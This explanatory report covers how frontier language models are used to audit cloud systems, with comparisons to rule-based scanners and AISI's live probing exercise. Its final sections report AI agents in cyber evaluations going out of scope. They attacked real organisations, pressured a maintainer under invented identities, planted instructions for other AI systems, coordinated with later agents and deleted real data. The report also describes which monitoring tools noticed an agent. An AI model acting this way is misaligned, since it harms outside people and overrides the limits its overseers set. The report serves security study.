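# Using frontier language models to audit cloud infrastructure: what the audits find and what they miss

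## What a cloud audit looks for and what a language model adds

A cloud audit is an authorised search of a cloud system for security weaknesses, so that its owner can fix them before an intruder uses them. For years, engineers did this by running scanners, programs that compare a system with a fixed list of checks, and reading the output. Since 2025, organisations have also used frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, equipped with tools for reading files and querying running systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, had several of them audit a test copy of its own research platform and published the results in July 2026 as *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a similar search of rented AI chip clusters by the research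 firm SemiAnalysis.

### Providers, tenants and who secures what

A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, owns data centres and rents out computing power, storage and finished software over the internet. Its customers, called tenants, commonly share physical equipment, and software keeps them apart. Virtualisation divides one machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Containers are a lighter arrangement in which programs run in separate compartments but share the core of one operating system. The US National Security Agency's *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) rated containers the weaker barrier because they share this core, so a flaw in the container software could let one tenant into the compartments of others on the same machine.

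Cloud tenants do not handle the machines themselves. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes them as working through a thin management layer over systems whose internals the provider does not reveal. Engineers call the shared system behind that layer the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines it as the part of a service that creates, reads, changes, deletes and lists resources, while the data plane does the service's everyday work. For example, launching a server is a control-plane action, but the running server belongs to the data plane. An intruder who can send the control plane the right requests may be able to copy a disk or open a network to the outside without breaking into a single machine.

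Identities and permissions determine who may send which requests. An identity is an account that the provider recognises, belonging to a person or to a program such as a nightly backup job. Its permissions state what it may do, and to which resources. Several layers together determine what an identity can actually do, so someone who reads only one can easily get the answer wrong. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on permissions in AWS, lists five: policies on the identity, policies on the resource, limits for the whole organisation, a ceiling on what the identity may ever receive, and temporary credentials for a single session.

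Many tenants describe their systems in infrastructure as code, text files that state which servers, networks and permissions should exist. A tool compares these files with the current state of the cloud and sends the requests needed to make the cloud match. An auditor can read the files to see how the system is meant to be set up, but the running system may differ because engineers can also make changes in other ways, such as through the provider's web portal.

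The provider and the tenant divide the work of securing all this under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. For rented virtual servers, AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for everything from the buildings up to and including the virtualisation layer. The tenant is responsible for the operating system inside its virtual machine, including security updates, and for its applications and firewall settings. The division varies with the type of service, as NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) explains.

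| What the tenant rents | What the provider secures | What the tenant secures |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: virtual servers, storage, networks | Physical equipment and the isolation between tenants | Operating system, applications, network rules |
| Platform: a managed place to run the tenant's own code | Hardware, operating system, networking and platform software | Its own code, the service's settings, network access between applications |
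| Finished software, such as email | All of that and the application too | Settings and access rules |

In every row, the tenant is also responsible for its data and its accounts. Tenants often assume that the provider does more than it does. NSA pointed out that this mistake is serious because the provider's systems carry out a tenant's instructions automatically, with no one at the provider to question a bad one. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance for executives, adds that the tenant carries the risk to its own data however the contract divides the tasks.

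The division also determines what an audit can usually cover. Tenants can and should test their own part of the cloud, within the provider's terms of service, but NSA noted that they usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure. Most tenants have to rely on the provider or an outside assessor to tell them whether the isolation between tenants holds.

### Misconfigurations, known vulnerabilities and zero-days

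A misconfiguration is a setting that gives more access or exposure than its owner intended. In its 2020 guidance, the NSA considered misconfiguration the most common cloud weakness and among the easiest to exploit. In one case it cited, from May 2017, a large defence contractor left sensitive government data and login credentials in cloud storage that anyone could open. Software updates don't fix misconfigurations, because the software can be working correctly while the setting differs from what the owner intended. Public read access is right for the pictures on a shop's website and wrong for its payroll, so an auditor can't tell from the setting alone whether it is a mistake.

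A known vulnerability is a publicly described software flaw for which a fixed version usually exists. The remedy is to update, so an auditor mostly needs to find out what software is running and how old it is. The public descriptions come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international effort to catalogue such flaws. CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that each flaw receives a unique identifier, so that different parties can be sure they mean the same flaw, and that an authorised numbering authority publishes its CVE record. The record can be very short. CVE Program's *About CVE Records* lists the identifier, a brief description, and references to reports and advisories.

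Much of the data that makes CVE records useful to a machine is added later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and other data through its National Vulnerability Database, but it has fallen behind. NIST (2026) conceded that it could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024, partly because submissions keep rising, and said it would move backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Tools that depend on the added fields therefore now have less data on some flaws.

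A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix or public description yet. Finding one means learning something new about a piece of software, which is a different job from checking whether a tenant has set it up properly and kept it up to date.

Published cloud audits mostly concern misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities. AISI looked for misconfigurations, and Nanos and colleagues say they had "not developed anything novel". One exception is the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), which describes hackathons where government teams used models to search their own public code for previously unidentified flaws. These flaws are hard to classify because they have no public description, like zero-days, but exist in one organisation's code, which that organisation can repair itself. The published record may also over-represent less serious cases, since anyone who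 finds a zero-day in widely used software has good reason not to disclose it until a fix is available.

A finding (one weakness that an audit reports) of any kind normally carries a severity grade of low, medium, high or critical. The usual standard for grading known vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. It has a base score for the flaw in general and environmental metrics that adjust that score to a particular deployment. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) observe in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* that an analyst has to supply the environmental metrics by hand each time. The grade therefore often describes how severe the flaw tends to be, which can be quite different from how severe it is on the machine in question.

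### How rule-based scanners work

*Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026) draws on public product documentation to describe four layers in a commercial cloud scanner. The first collects the tenant's settings through the provider's API. The second stores them as a table or as a graph of resources and their connections. The third applies a set of rules to the stored data, and the fourth ranks the results and sends them to whoever should deal with them.

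The simplest rules for known vulnerabilities check whether a machine runs a particular program at an affected version. The scanner's vendor can generate these rules automatically from the CVE feed, and customers then wait hours or days for the next release. Other rules must check further conditions, because a flaw may matter only if the internet can reach the service or someone has switched on a particular option. For these rules, Pathak writes, a person typically reads the CVE entry, decides which conditions count and writes a query, which takes several working days for a routine flaw. Nearly all advisories mention such conditions in their prose, but only some records hold them in structured fields that a conventional program can use. Rules for misconfigurations also check conditions, such as whether a storage folder is open to the public, but they have no CVE record behind them.

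Most of these rules judge one resource at a time because a vendor writes each rule once, for every customer, before seeing any customer's system. According to Goldberg and Engelberg, the vendor can know only the condition, the type of resource and the typical consequence in advance. It can't know whether the open port leads to a running server or whether another control already blocks the way, because that differs between tenants. The severity therefore has to be general too. In the production systems that Goldberg and Engelberg examined, 599 rules had produced 99,073 findings, and each rule gave the same severity every time it fired.

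This rigidity has advantages. A scanner costs little to run and applies every rule to every resource it knows about, and when it reports a problem, an engineer can see exactly which condition failed. Some scanners also look beyond single resources. Pathak describes rules that combine several facts, and the larger commercial platforms map possible attack paths. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre states that traditional scanners cannot trace vulnerabilities across service boundaries, which is fair to the code scanners its teams were using but too broad a claim about the whole market. *SkyEye* more carefully says that scanning products are good at flagging explicit faults, such as an overly permissive policy or an unused credential, but often cannot model privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains rights over several steps.

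### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on what they return. Yang and colleagues say a model becomes an agent when it is given a reasoning loop, access to external tools and a way to manage memory. The harness is the software that provides these and records what happens.

Goldberg and Engelberg built an agent that re-examines scanner findings. In one example, a scanner has flagged a firewall rule as high severity because it admits traffic from any address to a port meant for administrators. The agent starts with the hypothesis that an attacker on the internet could reach a service behind the firewall. It looks up what the rule protects and finds only load balancers, devices that spread incoming traffic over several servers. It then runs a second query to check whether those load balancers face the internet, and finds that all of them are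 internal. An attacker on the internet therefore has no way in, but someone already inside the network still does, so the agent lowers the severity to medium and records the two queries that led to the change.

Nobody wrote a rule for that sequence. The second check followed from the result of the first, and choosing checks this way is the main thing a language model adds. The same approach works on program code. *RealVuln* (2026), a comparison of code scanners, had language models explore code, form hypotheses about how data moves through it and refine their findings over several turns, with little guidance on what to look for. A model can also read the prose of an advisory, which describes many of the conditions that scanners miss.

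Because an agent chooses its next check, two runs can take different paths, and a run may never open the file that matters. A scanner works through its whole list, so some teams run one first and give the model its output as leads.

How far an agent gets depends on what it has to work with. An audit may have up to four inputs:

- source code, the programs that the tenant has written;
- configuration, meaning settings and permissions, often in the form of infrastructure as code;
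- live access, an account on the running system from which the agent can try things;
- public vulnerability descriptions, chiefly CVE records and vendors' advisories.

Code and configuration show what the builders intended. With live access, an auditor can check whether a suspected weakness is real, but risks disrupting something. Public descriptions are of little use until the auditor knows which software is running.

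### Three small flaws in one company

An invented case shows why the connections matter. A retailer keeps its records in the cloud. Every night, an automated job fills in a template with the day's sales and saves the report in a shared folder. An auditor could find three things wrong.

The first is that outside contractors can edit the template, because somebody gave them access so that a designer could change the layout. The worst a contractor could do, it seems, is spoil a report. The second is that the nightly job runs under an identity that can read every database in the company, including payroll, although the job only reads sales. Nobody can log in as the job, so the extra permission goes unused. The third is that anyone with a company account, including contractors, can open the folder where the reports are saved. The reports contain sales totals, which are not very sensitive.

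Suppose a contractor changes the template to query salaries and bank details as well as sales. The job has permission to read payroll, so when it runs that night, it saves this data in a folder the contractor can open. The contractor never accessed the payroll database directly and used only permissions the company had granted.

This is an attack chain, a sequence of weaknesses that together expose something none of them exposes alone. A rule-based scanner would probably report the job's broad permissions and the open folder as two unrelated, low-severity items. It might not report the template at all, because the company granted the right to change it on purpose. An agent that starts from a contractor's account could list what the account may change, find the template, and check which identity runs the job that uses it and where the output goes. It could also dismiss the template as harmless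 at the first step and move on. In AISI's exercise, the most capable models combined separate flaws in this way.

The retailer can prevent this theft without fixing all three flaws. If it restricts the job's permissions to the sales database, the contractor can still edit the template but will get only sales figures.

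## Reading source code and configuration files

In the simplest cloud audit, an auditor gives a model the source code and configuration files that an organisation uses to build its cloud, and no running system is touched. These files include application source code, infrastructure as code, and workflow files, which define how an automated service tests and deploys new code. Many organisations also use Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Its configuration files, called manifests, specify which containers should run and what each may do.

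In *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Bin Bari (2026) used a basic version of this method. Bin Bari joined all the configuration files in a repository into one text, kept each file's path, and told the model to look for eight kinds of misconfiguration. For each problem, the model returned a category, a severity and an explanation of at most two sentences. An agent can instead open files as it needs them. Either way, the model needs no account on the live system.

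Configuration files sometimes contain passwords, and they show an outsider how the defences fit together, so an organisation has to decide whether it may send them to an AI company. The files also describe only the intended set-up, which may differ from the running system.

### The UK government pilot

In 2026, the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre organised audits of this kind across nine government organisations. The centre is a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Teams met in person once a week for a month. The centre gave them access to frontier models, let them build their own tools, and carried the best ideas from each week into the next.

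The teams read only public repositories. The UK government encourages its departments to publish new source code unless they have a specific reason not to, and the code goes through extensive checks before publication. The teams could therefore send it to AI companies with little further review. Attackers can read the same code, so the teams aimed to find the flaws first.

Participants reported 407 findings. The critical ones could have let an intruder bypass a login, reach private data or run their own code on a government system. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other controls against them, but had not known about others. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* calls the new ones zero-days, but the centre describes them only as previously unknown. Departments fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that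 anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The whole month cost £13,000 in tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. That is about £32 per finding, excluding the time staff spent building tools and checking results. It is harder to judge how thorough the search was, because the centre did not publish a breakdown by severity or the number of findings that reviewers rejected, and nobody can calculate recall without an independent list of the flaws in those repositories. In November 2026, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported that an outside researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws. The teams missed any of these flaws that were already in the repositories the pilot covered.

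The centre planned a second phase with more departments, more models and code that is not public. By December, a UK government AI trial had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) and The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026). *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that the US civilian cybersecurity agency had a similar project, running Anthropic's Mythos model over federal source code.

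### Three ways to organise the work

One team in the UK pilot built a chain of six agents: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read and challenged the previous one's work, so a mistaken finding had to pass several checks. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives.

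Another team began with conventional scanners. Gitleaks looks for passwords and keys left in code, Semgrep for risky patterns in programs, Hadolint for mistakes in the files that build containers, and Trivy for known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. The team turned their output into a ranked list and passed it through three model stages:

- a discovery stage, which treated the scanner results as leads and read the source code against public catalogues of common weaknesses;
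- a chain-investigation stage, which combined individual findings into possible attack paths and gave each path to its own agent;
- a triage stage, which checked whether each finding was viable.

A third group condensed its audit of hundreds of services into five Claude Skills, each covering one domain. Skills are packages of guidance that Anthropic's Claude models can load for a particular kind of task. With these Skills, different people can repeat the audit on any repository and get consistent results.

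Instructions that narrow a search can also cause a model to miss weaknesses. *RealVuln* tested an open-source agent from GitHub's security team that picks three to five threat categories for each repository and ignores the rest. About 60% of its findings were real, but it found so few of the weaknesses present that two of the three rule-based scanners in the comparison scored higher. The UK team's Skills came from a much broader audit, so they may not have this problem, but they would still need updating as new kinds of flaw appear.

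The centre concluded that the structure around the model matters most, and that many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code when the tasks are well designed. It says AISI's research supports the same conclusion. The pilot alone is weak evidence for that conclusion because the centre published no results by team or model.

### A flaw in the deployment machinery

The centre describes in detail one critical finding, an old automation workflow in the repository of an important government digital service. The workflow accepted input from strangers and handled it unsafely while running with access to the project's credentials. The repository had a safeguard that held back contributions from unknown people, but it did not cover the way this workflow started.

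As a result, an outsider could have run code on the machine that executed the workflow. They might then have stolen the credentials available to that machine, tampered with proposed code changes and gained the status of a trusted contributor. An attacker who controls a repository may not need to break into the service, because the organisation's systems will deploy whatever the repository contains.

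Auditing files is a good way to find this sort of flaw. The workflow file shows what starts the automation, what input it takes and what it does with that input, so a careful reader can follow the whole path without touching a live system. Such files show less clearly how far an intruder could have gone, because they usually name the credentials they use without listing everything those credentials unlock.

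### Models against scanners on infrastructure as code

To compare a model with a scanner, a researcher needs files in which someone has already marked the weaknesses. How that person found the weaknesses can bias the comparison.

In a thesis, Bin Bari compared three rule-based scanners with four language models on 56 repositories. The repositories contained 744 files for Terraform, a common infrastructure-as-code tool, with 86 known misconfigurations. Bin Bari tested each model first with instructions alone, then with similar examples from a separate collection, each labeled secure or insecure. With these examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 82 of the 86 misconfigurations, and the best scanner, Tfsec, found 79. The published precision figures imply that Claude also raised about 120 false alarms, compared with 81 for Tfsec.

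The labels in this dataset came from running Tfsec and then having people verify its output. Bin Bari acknowledges that this may favour Tfsec. It may also inflate the models' false positive counts, because a real weakness that Tfsec missed and the reviewers did not add would count as a false positive for any model that reported it. A lead of three findings out of 86 is too small to show that Sonnet 4.6 is better at detection, and the labelling may explain part of the gap in false positives.

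Sonnet 4.6 and Tfsec tied on missing encryption, ports open to the whole internet and disabled logging, which an auditor can often recognise from a single setting. Tfsec did better on public storage and overly broad permissions, while Sonnet 4.6 did better on passwords left in code, loose rules for outgoing traffic and test settings that had ended up in production. In one repository, a label marked the environment as a test system and its network gave machines public addresses. All the scanners missed this, but Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reported it.

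*IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) used labels that seven people had made without relying on a scanner. They read 241 scripts for Puppet, Ansible and Chef, three tools that set up servers automatically, and marked 213 weaknesses of nine types, such as hard-coded passwords and unencrypted connections. GLITCH, a rule-based scanner, found about 85% of these weaknesses but raised nearly as many false alarms as correct ones. One of its rules treats any fixed value as a possible secret if the setting's name contains "user", so it flagged a harmless default username for a database.

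The models that Mei and Fu tested found fewer of the weaknesses than GLITCH. Their own system, IntelliSA, runs GLITCH first and then uses a small model to discard the warnings that look false. Mei and Fu trained the small model on verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4, which was much better at judging GLITCH's warnings than at finding weaknesses from scratch. The filtering removed most of the false warnings but also some real ones.

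The table shows selected results. The false positive counts, and all the counts for Mei and Fu, are calculated from the precision and recall published in the two works.

| Test | Tool | Real weaknesses found | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Bari, 86 weaknesses | Tfsec (rules) | 79 | 81 | 92% |
| | Checkov (rules) | 75 | 119 | 87% |
| | Terrascan (rules) | 45 | 75 | 52% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructions only | 78 | 121 | 91% |
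| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with examples | 82 | 120 | 95% |
| | GPT-5.1, instructions only | 44 | 93 | 51% |
| | GPT-5.1, with examples | 74 | 162 | 86% |
| Mei and Fu, 213 weaknesses | GLITCH (rules) | 180 | 150 | 85% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, better of two prompts | 135 | 105 | 63% |
| | GPT-5, better of two prompts | 147 | 107 | 69% |
| | Grok 4 Fast, better of two prompts | 157 | 61 | 74% |
| | IntelliSA (rules, then a trained filter) | 162 | 22 | 76% |

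The two halves of the table are not comparable because they cover different files and types of weakness. Mei and Fu also left out scripts that the reviewers had found clean, so false alarms in those scripts do not appear.

Both tests support the centre's view that the set-up matters. GPT-5.1 found 30 more misconfigurations when it had examples to compare with, though its false positives also rose. GPT-5 found 147 weaknesses when its prompt contained GLITCH's rules, but 91 when the prompt only defined each type of weakness. The choice of model also mattered. In the thesis, Mistral's Devstral 2 found 58 misconfigurations, while Sonnet 4.6 found 82 with the same examples.

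Earlier models did worse on whole files. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on real, hand-labelled Ansible and Puppet files. The models found 42% and 51% of the weaknesses when the prompt simply told them to analyse the code from a security perspective. A prompt that divided the task into steps raised both figures to at least 67%. AI companies have since released much stronger models than any in these comparisons, so a current model would probably find more.

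Some tests can't show whether a model improves on scanners. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (Ghorab and Saied, 2026) counted a Kubernetes setting as wrong if at least one of three scanners had flagged it, so a model would be penalized for noticing a problem that all three had missed. Scanners do miss a lot. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) tested ten of them on deliberately faulty manifests, and even the best two, KICS and Trivy, covered only 54% and 53% of the recommendations in the benchmark.

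Models have a clearer lead over rule-based scanners on application code. Every general-purpose model in *RealVuln* outscored all three rule-based scanners, usually by a factor of two or three, on a measure that weights recall much more than precision. A specialised AI scanner scored highest and found 81% of the vulnerabilities, though about six in ten of its reports were false. One likely reason for the clearer lead is that a flaw in a program often depends on how data moves through several files, while many weaknesses in the infrastructure tests are on a single line, where a fixed rule works well. The infrastructure tests also gave no credit for connecting several small flaws.

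### When the running system no longer matches its files

Configuration drift is a difference between a running system and the files that describe it. Drift can begin when a tool first builds the system. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs that leave a virtual machine without its intended firewall rules or apply permissions to only some of the services that need them, sometimes without an error message.

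Drift also occurs when people change the live system directly. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) draws on interviews at a major cloud provider to explain why they do it. In an emergency, engineers may not have time for the normal process. They may also try several settings by hand to tune performance, or temporarily switch on extra resources to investigate a fault. If nobody copies these changes back into the files, the files no longer match the live system.

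If an engineer opens a port during an outage so that a specialist can log in, then forgets to close it, the file will still list the port as closed. An auditor who reads only the file will report no problem. Drift between the file and the live system can also cause a false alarm, if someone has fixed a weakness on the live system but left the old setting in the file.

Live systems often drift from their configuration files. Two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week, according to industry data cited in *Demo* (2026), a paper on a tool for ranking drift. Terraform has a built-in command that lists the differences between the files and the live system, but it doesn't show which are dangerous. The tool in *Demo* sorts them with more than 60 rules. In a test on AWS systems, it cut the number of alerts by 73% while keeping 94% of the security coverage.

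Abuzakuk and colleagues tried using agents to check live systems. On a benchmark of faults in simulated cloud services, a single agent running an open-weight model completed 28.0% of the tasks. Two cooperating agents completed 43.8%, with one choosing and running the checks and the other interpreting the results. The benchmark tested general operating faults rather than security weaknesses, and the model was much less capable than frontier models, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current frontier model would do in an audit.

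When the researchers made one monitoring tool return nothing, without an error message, the single agent's success at locating faults fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. An empty reply can mean that there is nothing to report or that the tool is broken, and even a stronger model couldn't tell which if it asked only once. The two-agent system therefore has to check each property with at least two different tools before reaching a conclusion.

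### What the files leave out

Even files that match the running system exactly can lack the facts needed to judge whether a weakness matters. When Goldberg and Engelberg's agent re-examined scanner findings in real companies, 49% of its verdicts rested on evidence from outside the flagged resource, and 19% rested on evidence from another security product. An auditor with only the configuration files would not have seen that product's records, and could easily have reported a weakness that another control already blocked.

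The missing facts matter even more when a model proposes a repair, because a repair that looks safe in the file can break the system. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (Shaikh, 2026) measured how much it helps to give a model the system's topology, meaning which services are running and how they depend on one another.

Shaikh, a researcher at the software company Dynatrace, built an imitation healthcare system on Kubernetes with 36 deployed services and planted 31 misconfigurations in it. For 25 of these, a correct repair required information available only from the running system. For example, a service might have had no limits on its outgoing connections. The standard repair is to block all of them, which passes the scan but cuts the service off from others it needs, so a correct repair has to name the connections that should stay open. The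 other six served as a control because the scanner's message contained everything needed to repair them.

Four models each tried to repair all 31 misconfigurations twice. The first time, they saw the scanner's message and the service's current configuration. The second time, they also saw facts from the running system, such as which services called each other and which stored credentials each could read. On the 25 misconfigurations that depended on such facts, correct repairs rose from 11 of 99 attempts (11.1%) to 78 of 100 (78.0%). The first figure excludes one attempt that failed for a technical reason. On the other six misconfigurations, which served as a control group, the models got 23 of 24 right both times, so the improvement did not come simply from a longer prompt.

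The first score was low mainly because many of the correct repairs required an exact name that appeared nowhere in the prompt, so a model could supply it only by luck. In 88 of the 99 attempts, the model wrote a standard repair that would satisfy the scanner but lacked the value the system needed. Shaikh's scoring program looked for that value in the text of each repair and did not apply the repair to test it. It may therefore have marked down some repairs that would have kept the system running but allowed more access than necessary.

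The extra information helped with some kinds of repair more than others, and made one kind worse. Correct repairs to network rules rose from 0 to 19 out of 20, but correct repairs to permissions rose only from 1 to 6 out of 16, often because the model named the right type of resource but left out the specific one. For policies on how containers may run and where their software comes from, correct repairs fell from 8 to 5 out of 8. When given the identifier of the software version currently running, three of the four models changed which version a service used, although the correct repair only required adding a note to the configuration.

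Some systems collect such facts automatically. *KubeGuard* (2025) describes one that combines Kubernetes manifests with logs of user, program and network activity to propose tighter settings. But logs show only what happened while they were being recorded. Shaikh's system looked at five minutes of traffic by default. A connection that a hospital uses once a month to settle its accounts would probably not appear in that window, so a model that relied on the logs might block it.

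## Probing a running cloud environment

An agent with an account on a running cloud system can test a suspected weakness instead of inferring it from files. AISI's audit of its own research platform, published in July 2026, combined both approaches. The institute's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks on the audit.

The platform runs on AWS, and engineers define its infrastructure in Python code using the Cloud Development Kit. The models worked on a staging copy, a separate deployment where engineers test changes before they reach production, the system that researchers use every day. The copy held no real data and was completely independent of production, so the exercise could not disrupt anyone's research. According to AISI, the weaknesses in the copy applied equally to production.

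AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine and could run commands there, so the exercise did not test whether an outsider could break in. A dishonest employee would already have this access, and an intruder might get it by stealing a researcher's password. The attacker aimed to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data and steal credentials.

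### Three ways to run the audit

To review source code, the teams gave a commercial coding agent access to a private repository and asked it to act as a security reviewer. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's pilot did much the same with public code.

For automated probing, the teams gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access to the staging copy and told it to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. The agent chose and ran its own actions. They built this test with Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for evaluating models, so engineers had to set up the task before the first run.

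In the remaining method, a security researcher directed a commercial coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher followed the best leads by hand while the agent kept listing what else it could reach.

AISI did not publish the hours spent on each method, but it did compare them in general terms.

| Method | Effort to start | Noise | Human time overall | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
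| Source-code review | Lowest | Highest | Highest | Most reports rated high or critical, many of them overstated |
| Autonomous agent | Higher | Lower | Lower than source-code review | Found the five-step attack chain |
| Human approving each action | Highest | Lower | Lower than source-code review | Found the same underlying misconfiguration |

Source-code review was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because so many of its reports needed checking. The models rated the severity of their own findings, but an experienced engineer who knew the code found that many were less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were trade-offs AISI had made on purpose, and others were weaknesses that were already handled in another part of the code, which the model had not checked.

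The teams used a second model to filter some reports, but people still had to check the results against the code and the live system. This work fell to the most experienced engineers because it required knowing why the platform was built as it was. If a model produced 60 serious-looking reports in an afternoon and each took half an hour to check, an engineer would need 30 hours to check them all.

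The two live methods needed more initial work but gave more conclusive results. If an agent has read another researcher's data, an engineer does not have to work out whether some other control would have stopped it. However, live probing shows only what an agent managed to do on the paths it tried. Reviewing the source code could still reveal weaknesses on other paths, so it is better to combine code review with live probing than to choose between them.

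### A chain of five steps

Several models found and exploited critical flaws that AISI had not known about and has since fixed. These included faulty access controls, infrastructure misconfigurations, routes to privilege escalation and weaknesses in the supply chain (the outside software and services that go into a system). One misconfiguration let an intruder impersonate other users.

The main finding was a non-obvious misconfiguration in the environment's isolation, which both live methods uncovered. Exploiting it took five independent steps. An ordinary user who completed them could gain extra privileges, move laterally, and reach other users' data and running workloads, without those users having to click on anything or make a mistake.

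AISI's engineers understood the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. Such reviews often look at one change or one component at a time, and there are far too many combinations for a person to check. An account that can take 50 different actions, for example, has more than 250 million possible sequences of five different actions. An agent doesn't have to try them all, because it can abandon directions that lead nowhere.

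One frontier model with strong cyber skills found the attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Neither figure includes wages, and two weeks of work by staff from three teams must have cost far more. AISI also did not publish how many attempts failed to find the attack, so £150 is a poor estimate of what another organisation would pay to find something similar.

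Every model found something worth fixing, and AISI believes almost any recent model would give defenders useful results. Only the most capable models chained several flaws together. AISI noted that models had different strengths and might suit different methods, but it didn't name or rank them, so readers can't use the exercise to choose one. AISI expects that larger token budgets could help models find more problems.

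The exercise covered only one organisation, and AISI is unusual because its work includes testing the hacking skills of AI models and it already had the software to run an agent. Less experienced teams might take longer or get less from the same models. AISI also had no independent list of the flaws in its platform, so the share the models found is unknown, and there may be other chains as serious as this one.

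### What the monitoring noticed

The staging copy had the same defences and detection systems as production, so the exercise also showed how much of an attack AISI might notice. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event.

A more advanced system did better. It scans the cloud environment from outside and also runs a small sensor on the machines. It identified some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

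Both signs are fairly easy to notice. A patient intruder who made fewer attempts might not have triggered the same alerts, and many individual requests in a cloud attack can look legitimate because they use permissions the account really has. The exercise also did not test whether staff would have understood an alert and stopped the agent in time. AISI did not report whether the advanced system flagged any of the five steps in the main attack.

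An organisation can use an audit like this to learn which of its alarms work. It also needs working alarms to supervise the agent, which has valid credentials, tools for exploiting weaknesses and instructions to use them.

### When agents attack the wrong systems

About three weeks after AISI published the cloud exercise, agents in a separate AISI test attacked people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must complete a task such as finding protected data. It carried out 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that AI companies use to block dangerous cyber activity.

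In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

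The worst case involved an open-source project. An agent submitted malicious code to it, then posed as invented people to press a maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents used the accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

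The agents took these actions to complete the task. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people. It thought such instructions were unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

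A cloud audit could create similar pressure. A well-secured system may contain nothing that an agent can exploit within the rules, so an agent whose only goal is to get in may start looking for a way in outside the rules. AISI lists persistence among the causes of the incident, but an agent also needs persistence to find a five-step attack chain.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed similar problems in the company's own tests, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

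One of these incidents shows how an audit might reach the wrong target. Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model identified the company it found as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched and the system was reachable. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions about scope would probably have helped.

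They might not have been enough for Mythos 5. In another of the incidents, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic replayed the run with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

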